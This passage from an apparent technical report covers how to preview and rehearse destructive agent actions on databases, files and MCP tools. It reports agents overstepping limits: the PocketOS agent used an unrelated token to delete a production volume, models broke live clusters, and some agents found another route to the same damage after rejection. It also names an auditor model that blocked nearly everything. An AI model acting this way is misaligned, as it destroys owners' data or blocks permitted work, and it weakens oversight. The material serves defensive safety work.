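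The agent finds the missing orders only if it thinks of counting them. A more general check uses `pg_stat_xact_user_tables`, a built-in view with the number of rows that the current transaction has inserted, updated and deleted in each table. The agent can add this line before the rollback:

```
SELECT relname, n_tup_del FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables WHERE n_tup_del > 0;
```

The result shows 180 deleted rows for `customers` and 900 for `orders`, even if nobody involved knew about the cascade.

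If the figures are right, the agent can end the transaction with `COMMIT` instead, which makes the deletion it has just examined permanent. A harness could automate this decision. For the test accounts, it might commit only if the transaction has deleted exactly 120 customers and no orders, and otherwise roll back.

All these statements have to run in the same database session. Some agent tools open a new connection for each call or commit after every statement, as the SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested did. With such a tool, the change is already committed when `ROLLBACK` runs, and PostgreSQL returns only a warning that no transaction is in progress. The sequence is worth trying on a scratch table first.

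### What a rollback doesn't undo

While the transaction is open, PostgreSQL keeps a lock on every row it has deleted. Other sessions can still read those rows, but if one of the 60 real customers places an order, the website has to wait for the transaction to end. The wait may be a fraction of a second if the agent sends the rehearsal as one batch, but it could be minutes if the agent leaves the transaction open while it generates its next tool call or asks the employee a question. SQLite allows only one writer at a time, so an open rehearsal blocks every other change to the database.

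Commands such as TRUNCATE and most forms of ALTER TABLE lock the whole table, so nobody else can even read it. PostgresAI, a company that sells PostgreSQL tools and services, notes on its blog that PostgreSQL releases table locks only when the transaction ends. Rehearsing such a command on a busy production database can therefore cause an outage, even though the rollback restores the data. The agent can set `lock_timeout` to cancel a statement that waits too long for a lock, but this doesn't limit how long the agent holds a lock it already has.

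A rollback also undoes only changes to the database's own data. Suppose a trigger sends the warehouse's computer a cancellation whenever the shop deletes an order. The rehearsal would cancel 900 deliveries, and they would stay cancelled after the rollback restored the orders in the shop's database.

Some changes inside the database also survive a rollback. PostgreSQL usually numbers new rows with a sequence, a counter that gives out each number once. It doesn't reuse numbers after a rollback, because another session may already have received the next one. If the shop's last order is number 60,000 and the agent rehearses a script that adds 50 orders, the next customer's order is number 60,051. This is usually harmless, but a business that needs unbroken invoice numbers would have to explain the gap.

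A rehearsal can also succeed where the real run fails. PostgreSQL can postpone some checks until the commit, so a transaction that ends in `ROLLBACK` skips them. Running `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before the rollback makes PostgreSQL run these checks.

### Rolling back a dropped table

In one part of their study, Kaya and colleagues used a script instead of an agent to open a transaction, drop an orders table and roll back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB, which is derived from MySQL, did not. All four restored the rows when the script deleted them instead of dropping the table.

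MySQL and MariaDB commit any open transaction before they carry out a DROP, so a later `ROLLBACK` cannot undo it. Of the 21 scripted mistakes that applied to at least two of the four programs, this was the only one whose outcome differed between them under default permissions and with no backup. An agent that has learned on PostgreSQL to put every risky statement between `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK` would destroy the table if it did the same with a DROP on MySQL.

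The automatic commit also saves whatever came earlier in the transaction. If the agent rehearses the shop's DELETE on MySQL and then tries an ALTER TABLE in the same transaction, the deletion becomes permanent too. Statements that change user accounts also trigger an automatic commit.

On PostgreSQL, the agent can rehearse some of the destructive commands for which EXPLAIN can't produce a plan. It can run `TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` in a transaction, find that both the customer and order tables are empty, and roll back, although the website can't read either table until the rollback. PostgreSQL refuses to run `DROP DATABASE` inside a transaction, so a careless attempt to rehearse it causes an error and leaves the database in place.

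### Clones and branches

Locks on a copy of the database don't block customers, because no customer uses the copy. The agent can commit changes there, drop whole databases and take as long as it needs.

Copying a large database in the ordinary way is slow. According to PostgresAI, PostgreSQL's own copying program typically runs at 300 to 500 MiB per second, so a 1 TiB database takes between 35 minutes and an hour. Few people would wait that long to check one DELETE statement, and each copy needs another 1 TiB of disk space.

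With copy-on-write storage, a new clone starts as a set of references to the original's data blocks, so creating it takes seconds, however large the database is. The original and the clone share each block until one of them changes it. The system then writes the changed version to a new place while the other database keeps using the old one, so the clone uses extra space only for the differences.

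If the storage system copied only the pages that changed, the shop's rehearsal would write at most 1,020 pages, or about 8 MB, plus the database's log. The customer table fills 120 pages of 8 KB each, and the 900 orders are spread over at most 900 pages.

PostgresAI sells a cloning system of this kind, called DBLab. According to PostgresAI's *questions and answers*, DBLab copies the production database to a separate machine and keeps the copy up to date by continuously receiving production's changes. It then creates clones from that copy with ZFS, a copy-on-write file system, or LVM, a Linux program for managing disks. The production server needs no special software. A clone kept for one line of work is often called a branch, after the branches in Git, and PostgresAI promotes a separate branch for every proposed code change. Another vendor, pgEdge, advertises copy-on-write branches "in seconds"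 in *Postgres at AI speed. Anywhere it needs to run*.

A clone solves the locking problem, but changes made on it can still affect outside systems. If the clone contains the trigger that contacts the warehouse, along with the warehouse's address and password, a deletion on the clone cancels real deliveries. Someone has to block the clone's network access or remove such credentials. Someone also has to check that the agent is connected to the clone and not to production, because the results would look the same on either.

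### Rehearsing a command that changes files

Ordinary file systems have no equivalent of `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK`, so an agent has to rehearse a clean-up script on a copy of the files. Comparing the copied folder before and after the run shows what the script changed, including files it doesn't name.

The command must not be able to reach files outside the copy. Running the faulty Bengaluru script from inside a copied folder would have made no difference, because the script used a path that began at the root of the file system. Links can also lead out of a copy, as the junctions in the Windows developer's mirror did. A container or sandbox that hides the real files from the command gives better protection than a copied folder alone.

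Cordon, the research prototype by Chen and colleagues, combines such copies with a way to hold back effects that a copy can't contain. It sits between the model and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction:

1. Before each shell command, Cordon copies the project into a temporary folder and adds the changes from earlier steps. The command can write only there, and network access is off by default.
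2. Afterwards, Cordon records which files the command created, changed or deleted. Later steps see these changes, but the real project stays as it was.
3. Emails, chat messages and other outward actions go into an outbox, which stores the recipient, the content and the earlier results that the content came from.
4. At the end, Cordon checks all the pending changes and messages together. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards both.

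The joint check can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigates a fault by reading a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may contain the key. In another, a clean-up command stays inside the folder where it is allowed to work. A sandbox would let it run, but Cordon counts the files the command deleted from the copy, finds more than its rules permit and discards the deletions.

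An outbox works best for messages that need no answer. If the agent must book a courier and email the tracking number, holding back the booking leaves it with no number to send. A rollback can't undo anything already sent, so Cordon only records it for later repair.

Cordon makes ordinary copies rather than copy-on-write clones, so the delay before each command grows with the size of the project. To limit the delay, Cordon leaves several folders out of its snapshots, including Git's own data and installed packages. This could make a rehearsal less accurate for commands that depend on those folders.

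When Cordon approves a task, it applies the changes from the copy instead of running the commands again, so a second run can't produce a different result. *LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to make agents faster. A small model guesses the main model's next tool calls and runs them in a copy of the environment. If the main model then makes the same calls, the agent continues from the copy's state instead of running the tools again.

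### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. The workflows covered five kinds of risk, with nine workflows for each: writing to sensitive files directly, writing to them through a command, sending out a secret, sending out data derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once.

Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 cases. Versions of existing defences, such as filters on tool calls or outgoing text, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage was done. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect.

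The perfect score is limited evidence because Chen and colleagues designed both Cordon and the workflows, which contain the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks. Only nine of the workflows involve mass deletion. None are harmless, so the suite can't show how often Cordon would stop an action it should have allowed. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, 100% for both on the other). Those scores measure whether the agent finished the task and don't count needless approval requests.

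The effect on speed depended on whether a reviewer approved the risky actions. Tasks took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon. With Cordon, they took 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected the risky actions, because the agent stopped earlier, and 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved everything, including the wait for approval. The slower cases were mostly mass deletions, where Cordon had to record and discard many changes.

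In a separate test without a language model, Chen and colleagues ran five scripted sequences in which an agent's step went wrong. They undid the step, checked what was left of it, and tested whether the task could continue:

| Method | Median time to undo | Median number of leftover differences | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 trials |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
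| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Restoring or resetting in Git left behind new files that Git did not track. Adding `git clean` removed them, but the task still failed in the sequence where the agent had changed file permissions. To undo the changes, Cordon only had to discard its copy, but it does more work in advance, so the failed step, undo and check together took 179 ms, compared with 100 to 111 ms for the Git methods.

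Cordon's rollback covers only changes that pass through its copy. The shop's DELETE goes to a database server, which Cordon doesn't copy along with the project folder. Cordon could hold the statement back as an outward action, but the agent would still need a clone of the database to see that running it would remove 180 customers and 900 orders.

### PGAIBench: models changing live databases

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (November 2026) tested how much a database clone helps. PGAIBench is a benchmark in which frontier models change PostgreSQL databases while other programs are using them. Each test system is a cluster of two servers. The primary accepts changes, and the standby repeats them from the primary's log so that it can answer queries or take over if the primary fails.

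PostgresAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells DBLab, and its founder and chief executive, Nikolay Samokhvalov, wrote the benchmark. In an October 2026 note, he describes the company's current approach as testing changes on a copy of the customer's data and getting the owner's approval before the changes reach production.

Models acting alone broke live clusters 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score on the benchmark, but in all five attempts at one task, it violated an implied rule against restarting the database. Three attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped during a rehearsal, but only because they exceeded a limit the model had set for itself.

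PostgresAI proposes dividing the work into three roles. An AI "Analyst" investigates the problem, writes a change request and tests it on a clone, but can't write to production. A second model, the "Auditor", reads the request and the measurements from the clone, and can approve the request, reject it or send it back. The "Actor", an ordinary program with fixed rules, is the only part that can change production. It runs every step on a two-server clone before applying the approved ones.

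Even without a second model, the clone stopped many failures, including broken queries, long waits for locks and standbys that had stopped keeping up. A clone of the primary alone would not show the last of these. For instance, if someone raises a certain limit on locks on the primary before the standby, the standby stops applying the primary's changes until someone restarts it with a limit at least as high.

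PostgresAI tested the full arrangement by replaying the models' earlier changes through the clone and the Auditor. Together these blocked 12 of the 13 changes known to be harmful and approved 377 of the 378 others. This reduced the share of harmful changes from 3.3% (13 of the original 391) to about 0.3% (1 of the 378 approved).

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. PostgresAI calls the replay "retrospective and in-sample", meaning it tested the design on the same runs it had been studying. The 378 other changes were "safe or unclassified", so some may have done harm that nobody identified. The replay also included only 13 harmful changes. Even if these were independent, the result would be compatible with a true blocking rate as low as 64%.

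A replay also can't show what a model would do after a rejection. An Analyst whose request is rejected might write a better one, or it might find another way to do the same damage, as some agents did in the trials by Kaya and colleagues.

### What a clone can miss

Grok 4.7 looked for indexes that no query was using and dropped them. Checks on the primary server missed the harm, but the change crippled a replica, a server that answers queries from its own copy of the data. PostgreSQL counts index uses separately on each server, so an index can show zero uses on the primary while important queries on another server rely on it. A rehearsal reveals this problem only if the clone includes the replica and someone runs the replica's usual queries on it.

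A small test copy can fail to show how a table's size affects a change. Dropping a table with 128 rows takes milliseconds. In one PGAIBench scenario, the production table holds 5.1 TiB, and PostgresAI warns that dropping it can delay the standby. A full copy-on-write clone would have as much data as production, although its disks may be faster or slower.

Testing a change on a clone, even one of the right size, doesn't show how it will interact with live traffic. Suppose an agent tries to change the structure of the orders table while a slow report is reading it. The change needs a lock on the table, so it has to wait for the report to finish, and every new query on the table has to wait behind the change. The website can stop working before the change begins. On a clone with no other users, the same command gets its lock immediately.

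A rehearsal can also miss problems caused by idle connections. PostgresAI describes a function that creates a temporary table each time it runs. The function passes a test with no idle connections, but with thousands of them, the servers' internal coordination becomes a bottleneck. Catching such problems requires imitating production traffic, which is much harder than copying the data.

### How models read the rehearsal results

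The measurements from the clone helped most of the models that acted as Auditor by showing that some suspicious-looking changes were harmless. Two models misread the measurements in opposite ways.

GLM-5.3 approved a dangerous change to a large table after a fast, error-free test on a clone with a much smaller table. The summary of the test was accurate, but only for the clone. The change used `SET NOT NULL`, which forbids null values in a column. PostgreSQL normally has to read the whole table to check for existing nulls, and it blocks all other use of the table while it does so. This took almost no time on the clone, but if PostgreSQL reads 1 GB per second, a 600 GB table would be unavailable for ten minutes.

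Claude Haiku 5.5 overreacted to irregular measurements from the clone and blocked almost everything. Such a reviewer prevents harm, but people would soon stop using it or override its decisions. Its behaviour also shows that the approval of 377 out of 378 changes doesn't hold for every model used as the Auditor, so the choice of model makes a large difference.

A test summary is easier to judge if it includes the production figures. A reviewer might approve a change after reading only "Completed in 4 milliseconds", but would have reason to ask for a larger test if the summary added that the test ran on 2,000 rows, while the production table has 900 million rows and 300 open connections.

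## Why a preview for one tool does not serve another

Each preview described so far works for only one program or a small family of programs. An agent may use PostgreSQL, Kubernetes, Terraform and `rm` within an hour, and a preview from one doesn't show what the others will do. A single preview that worked for every tool would be very useful, but it is hard to build because a preview has to contain the logic of the operation it describes.

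### The logic inside a preview

A program has to apply the database's cascade rule to work out that the shop's DELETE would remove 900 orders. `git clean -n` has to check which files Git tracks. A Terraform plan depends on the state file and on the fact that Amazon can't encrypt an existing database in place.

A tool's developers have already written the logic that determines what the real operation affects, so they can often reuse it in a dry run. Anyone else has to write it again and update it whenever the tool changes.

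Rehearsals partly avoid this problem because they run the real program, but someone still has to copy whatever the program acts on. A customer can't copy the internal systems of a payment company or a cloud provider.

### Missing and incompatible previews

Many operations have no preview because nobody has written one. *Support --dry-run flag for tool calls* (2026) is a feature request for avelino/mcp, a program that can call many different tools. It proposes an option that would print the exact request without sending it, so that users could check risky calls such as sending a Slack message. A general program can do this for any tool, but the printed request would not show how many people would receive the message.

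Dry-run options differ in how much they check, and tools written for agents continue this pattern:

- AirMCP's *Dev / Test Plugins* describes a `_dryrun` parameter that skips the tool's own code and, by default, returns a check of the parameters.
- A package from cappylab runs a destructive tool only if the operator has switched off dry-run mode and the agent has added `__confirm: true` to the call. Without the agent's confirmation, it returns a "preview" that repeats the call's arguments.
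- A file server from mcp4h accepts a `preview` setting and shows the user how the text of a file would change.
- Renovate, which updates the outside packages a project depends on, has a separate `dry_run` tool that publishes nothing and returns a report.

Only the previews from mcp4h and Renovate show what would change. An agent that has learned to trust one of them could easily also trust a preview that only checks parameters.

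A harness also can't parse all these results in the same way. Terraform's JSON lists "delete" among an object's actions, while Amazon EC2 returns an error to indicate that the real request would be allowed. Renovate's report has a field called `ok`, which is false if the run failed or found a serious problem. Developers who want a harness to hold every operation that deletes more than 100 objects would have to write a separate parser for each format, and many previews don't include the number of objects to be deleted.

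A general program may fail to identify a preview as a preview. PolicyLayer, whose program enforces rules on tool calls, rates Renovate's preview tool as high risk on its page *dry run*. A harness that followed this rating might ask for approval before every preview.

### A task that uses several tools

Suppose the shop keeps its oldest orders in a table called `old_orders`, which has 40,000 rows. The employee asks the agent to move them to cheaper storage. The agent plans three steps:

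1. Export the table to a file and upload the file to Amazon's S3 storage.
2. Read the file back from S3 and check that it has 40,000 rows.
3. Delete the table with `DROP TABLE old_orders`.

Suppose an agent has to upload a backup of a PostgreSQL table to S3, check the backup, and then drop the table. The agent can preview the upload with `--dryrun`, which prints the file's name and destination but uploads nothing. The check then fails because S3 has no file to read. The agent can also drop the table in a transaction and roll back, which shows that the command works. Each result is accurate, but none shows whether the backup is complete, and dropping the table is safe only if it is.

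The check could also pass when the new backup doesn't exist. If S3 has a file of the same name from a test last month, the agent will find 40,000 rows in that file. In the real run, the upload would replace the old file, so if the disk filled up during the export, the agent could overwrite a complete backup with a partial one.

For a joint preview, the checking tool would have to read from a simulated S3 that contains the simulated upload. Cordon does something like this for files in a project folder, but it can't do so for outside services in general.

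The agent can often avoid the problem by actually carrying out the steps that only add something and previewing just the deletion. In this case, it would upload the backup under a new name, check the uploaded copy, and then show the employee the result of the check and the table it intends to drop. A mistake in the backup would waste only some storage space and time, as long as the agent stopped if the check failed.

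This approach requires the irreversible step to come last. Suppose an agent has to close a customer's account at a payment company and then delete the customer from the shop's database, using a reference number that the payment company issues when the account closes. The agent can't preview the database deletion with the real reference number until it has closed the account.

### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

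The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers tools, and a client, usually part of the harness, can list and call them. The current version, from July 2026, doesn't define a common preview, though the protocol would be a natural place for one. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that clients should show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, but this has the same weakness as a confirmation prompt that displays only the command.

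The protocol also has no session that connects one call to the next. If an agent sends `BEGIN`, `DELETE` and `ROLLBACK` in separate calls, the server can't assume they belong together. To support such a rehearsal, the server can either return a transaction identifier that the model must include in each later call, or accept the whole rehearsal in one call.

Instead of previews, MCP has annotations, which are labels that a server's author can attach to a tool. The schema reference of the Model Context Protocol defines four that describe behaviour:

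| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, rather than only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The defaults are cautious, so a client should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive.

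A hint applies to the whole tool, so a tool that runs any SQL statement would have `destructiveHint: true` whether the agent used it to delete one customer, delete all 10,000 or count them. "Idempotent" is also easy to mistake for "safe". Deleting a disk by its identifier is idempotent because a second attempt changes nothing, but the first may already have destroyed the data.

Hints can also be false. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway, as the maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting clients decide how much weight to give it. Many servers leave the hints out, and in March 2026 no client displayed them in its approval prompts.

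Clients mostly use hints to decide whether to ask for confirmation. In the blog post's example, an agent is cleaning up old files, and the client lists what the agent is about to delete. The hint only triggers the confirmation dialog, and the file names have to come from the call's arguments. If the agent passed a pattern such as `*test*`, the client could show only the pattern.

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) is the closest proposal to a standard preview. A client would send a tool's name and the intended arguments in a `tools/resolve` request, and the server would return hints for that call. For example, a tool called `manage_files` has to be labelled destructive because it can delete files, but the server could label a call that only reads a file as read-only, which would reduce unnecessary prompts. The hints would not show which files a deletion would remove, and the proposal's possible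 extensions concern permissions, costs and usage limits.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists the proposal as a draft, and the July version of the protocol doesn't include it. The maintainers plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to the protocol's blog.

A standard preview request would let harnesses read every preview in the same way, but each server's developers would still have to write the logic that generates its previews. A server without that logic could return a correctly formatted preview that only repeats the call's arguments.

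### The Reversibility Classes registry

Labels also require work on each tool. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and assigned each to one of five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | 333 | Go ahead |
| R1 | Restorable | 31 | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| R2 | Compensable | 18 | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
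| R3 | Hard to recover | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 | Never act alone |

They also wrote 58 rules, covering 40 tools, that lower the class for certain arguments. These rules need care because even a SELECT statement can call a function that changes data.

Waghmare and Sufi found comparable MCP hints for 481 of the tools and converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0 and other open-world tools R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they were destructive and R1 if not. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 of them and lower for 33. No combination of hints can produce R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were mismatched.

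Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry had read-only hints. A client that skipped confirmation for any tool with a read-only hint would run all ten without asking. If a client required approval for tools at R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry would remove the prompt for 20 tools and add one for 41.

These mismatches don't prove that the hints are wrong, because the registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. The review is weak evidence, since Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches that an AI had proposed.

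The sample also overrepresents the middle classes, because it includes every R1 and R2 tool. Sufi agreed with 58 of 68 labels in the two extreme classes, R0 and R4, but with only 1 of 31 in R1. If the agreement rate within each class held across the registry, overall agreement would be about 74% instead of 51%. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who could restore the earlier state and whether outsiders had seen the change. The answers depend on where a company uses the tool, so a fixed label can't account for them.

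Waghmare and Sufi then applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, on two benchmarks. They counted the points where their gate would have required approval. The gate also treated any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent had read data, unless the destination was on an approved list.

In 29 runs, a successful attack could be linked to a particular action. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asked before every write would have paused 18. The gate would have paused the other 11 only because it treated a web request as a possible way to leak data. On 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, so the gate's classes didn't reduce the number of prompts. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt.

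A replay can't show whether people would have approved the right actions or what the agent would have done after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi state that their evidence doesn't establish that the whole registry is accurate, that real harm is reduced, or that recovery is generally reliable.

### PocketOS and a deletion without a preview

The deletion of PocketOS's live database in April 2026 shows how much a preview can depend on the service provider. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, a cloud company. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment when a login failed. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk).

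The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent used the token to call Railway's API, through which programs control the service, and sent the command `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier. The API deleted the volume at once, without a preview or confirmation.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms this. Railway's website already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours and let users review a list of staged changes before applying them. The agent got neither protection because it used the API. One route to an operation can therefore lack a preview that another route provides.

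Railway had documented the difference in its API documentation, but an agent would see the warning only if it looked there first. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread about another customer's volume that was deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

A useful preview would have shown that the volume belonged to production, that it contained a live database and that its backups would be deleted with it. Railway had this information, but the agent's command contained only an identifier. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. If this one is correct, a preview that named the production environment would have contradicted the guess, though the agent would still have had to read the preview and stop.

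Crane asked for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Railway instead chose to delay deletion, so a volume deleted through the API now remains recoverable for 48 hours, as one deleted on the website already did (*Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). Abdelwahab attributes the change to Railway's principle that users should be able to undo every action.

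A delay also suits automatic scripts. According to Abdelwahab, customers' deployment scripts rely on the API to act on an authenticated request without further confirmation. A mandatory confirmation would stall such a script until someone answered, whereas a delay lets it continue. Railway also doesn't have to work out how important a volume is, since the same delay protects test disks and live databases.

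However, someone has to notice the mistake within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because customers depended on the database, but a company might not miss an old archive for months. The delay before permanent removal can also make a listing misleading. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a user saw deleted volumes still on the list, assumed the deletion had failed and kept trying to delete them. Railway explained that the volumes were waiting for permanent removal and that it had emailed a link to restore them.

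Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, but Halamish and Tokarev say some recent data never came back. Crane's post predates the recovery, so it can't settle the disagreement.

### A general layer that intercepts calls

Every tool call passes through the harness, so one program there could preview them all. Foreguard, an early-stage project, attempts this for MCP. It sits between the client and the tool server, passes on read-only calls and stops calls that would change something, so the tools don't need their own dry-run modes.

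Foreguard classifies a call by the words in the tool's name and by its arguments. It treats `get_and_delete` as a change despite the "get", and it stops anything that isn't clearly read-only. A server's read-only hint can't override a suspicious name. Its developers tested it on the names of 98 tools from ten servers. For the 63 tools that had a read-only hint, its classification matched the hint in 51 cases. In the other 12, it erred on the side of caution by treating a tool declared read-only as one that makes changes.

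The test shows that Foreguard can often identify when to stop a call, assuming the hints are right. It doesn't measure whether the previews are accurate. For a file, Foreguard reads the current version and shows the lines that would change. This works because file-writing tools usually receive the new text as an argument. For other operations, the preview mostly restates the arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Foreguard would classify the shop's DELETE as a change, but it couldn't report 180 customers or 900 orders because the statement doesn't contain those counts.

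Foreguard also receives only calls that go through MCP, so it would have missed the PocketOS agent's request if the agent sent it from Cursor's built-in shell. Even if the request had gone through MCP, Foreguard could have displayed only the volume's identifier.

Tasks with several steps cause a further problem. By default, Foreguard answers a stopped call with a simulated success so that the agent can continue planning. In the `old_orders` example, the agent would receive a success message for the backup, but its check for the backup file would run for real and find nothing. If last month's file were still there, the check would pass and the agent would request the deletion, which Foreguard would also stop and record.

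Foreguard can later run the recorded calls against the real tools. By default it replays only the calls that make changes, so it would upload the backup and drop the table without repeating the check in between. The user has to confirm each change unless they add `--yes`. The later recorded calls also can't include an identifier that the real backup tool would have created, because the simulated backup never produced one.

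The `--approve` mode handles this task better, although it doesn't show the user the whole task in advance. Foreguard prompts the user about each change and carries it out once they agree, so the backup already exists when the agent checks it, before requesting the deletion.

Developers could add a module for each kind of tool, such as one that rehearses PostgreSQL statements in a transaction and another that reads Terraform plans. The harness could then show all the results in one format, but the general layer would be a collection of tool-specific previews that someone has to maintain. A proposed framework for using such modules as interceptors in MCP was still a draft when WorkOS described it, and it would not supply the modules' logic.

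A general layer is therefore more useful for stopping calls than for previewing them. It can stop unfamiliar calls even when their effects are unknown, but describing those effects requires the tool's own logic, a copy on which to run the operation, or a language model's prediction, which may be wrong.

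## Predicting the effect when the tool offers no preview

If a tool can't preview a command and there is no copy to test it on, a program can check the command without running it, or a language model can predict the result.

### Checking whether a command is valid

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks shell commands before an agent runs them. It applies three checks:

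- Syntax: `bash -n`, a mode in which the shell reads a command without running it, must accept the command.
- Program: the command must name an installed program.
- Options: every option must appear in the program's help text or manual.

If an agent invents an option and writes `git clean --preview`, for example, the option check catches the mistake.

The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples from a human-written collection. Althoubi made the rest by adding errors to valid commands, split equally among nonexistent programs, broken syntax, invented long options and invented short options. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

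The syntax and program checks caught every error of the kinds they test for and never rejected a valid command. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, which sometimes missed a real option in the help text.

False alarms would matter more in practice than in this test, where four out of five commands were invalid. If an agent wrote 1,000 commands and 20 were invalid, the checker would, at the same rates, catch 19 of them and reject 98 valid commands, so about five in six rejections would be mistaken. Althoubi therefore proposes blocking a command only if the syntax or program check fails, and merely warning about options. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option lowers the share of valid commands with a warning to 7.0%. The test can't show how many errors this would miss, because none of the planted errors was of that kind.

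Nobody knows how many real mistakes the checker would catch, because the errors in the tests were artificial and Althoubi tried only 42 commands written by a Claude model, all of them valid. Collecting the options can also be risky, because the checker reads the output of `--help`, and a home-made clean-up script that ignores its arguments would start deleting files when run with that option.

As with EXPLAIN, a valid command can still delete the wrong thing. `rm -rf uploads` passes all three checks whether `uploads` holds temporary files or customers' pictures. Althoubi acknowledges that the checker can't catch harmful but valid commands. It mostly catches commands that would have ended in an error message anyway.

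### Edits that land in the wrong place

Some mistakes produce no error message. Suppose an agent reads the shop's settings file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. If someone adds a line at the top before the agent makes the edit, the agent overwrites the wrong lines and receives a message that the edit succeeded. Althoubi calls this a silent failure.

To measure such failures, Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, specified the correct result of each in advance, and expressed the edits in several formats. In some trials, Althoubi also changed the file's indentation or moved its lines before applying the edit.

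| How the edit identifies its place | Silent failures |
|---|---|
| Line numbers, after the text moves by one line | 99.1% |
| Name of a function, in an unchanged file | 12.7% |
| Exact quotation of the old text | 0% |
| Approximate match with the old text | 2.3% |
| Approximate match, for edits in several places | 39.3% |

Function names don't reliably identify the code to edit, because a file can contain two functions with the same name. Exact quotations are safe only if the editing program rejects the edit when the quoted text appears more than once. When Althoubi let the program use the first match, 2.0% of these edits failed silently.

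Althoubi's own editing program refuses any uncertain match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but on altered files it completed only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for approximate matching. The agent has to retry after a refused edit, but a silent error can spoil all the work built on it.

Deletions can use the same protection. The shop's statement deletes customers by identifier but also requires "test" in the address, so it skips any customer whose current address lacks it. PocketOS's agent sent only a volume's identifier, so Railway's API had nothing to check it against. If the API had also required the volume's name and environment, a request that paired the production volume's identifier with "staging" would have failed.

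### Checking what a command takes for granted

A command can be valid in general but impossible in a particular project, for instance because it runs a test that doesn't exist. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,398 recorded runs of a programming agent and found that 9,595 tool calls, about 8% of the total, relied on a false assumption about the project. Recovering from one typically took three more steps.

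StateMirror identifies the assumptions behind a tool call and checks each one against the live project without running the call. These assumptions can concern files and folders, Python modules and the names they define, tests, installed programs, and the arguments of the agent's tools. For `pytest test_sqlparse.py::test_tokenize`, it checks that the file exists and then that it contains a test of that name. If it can't determine whether an assumption holds, it lets the call through.

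Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs, 1,401 of which contained a false assumption. It caught 1,011 of these (72.2%) and raised 64 false alarms, so 94.0% of its warnings were correct. The best of three language models acting as judges caught 749 and raised 330 false alarms. The judges received only a condensed description of the project, while StateMirror read the live project. The comparison therefore supports reading the live project over relying on a description, but it doesn't show how the judges would have done with the same access. StateMirror took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with more than 14 seconds for each judge.

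In live use, StateMirror checked 3,829 actions and gave 50 warnings, and the next error message confirmed 46 of them. On 79 tasks where it found a problem, blocking the faulty call reduced the agent's working time by 15.8% and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processed by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without the blocking.

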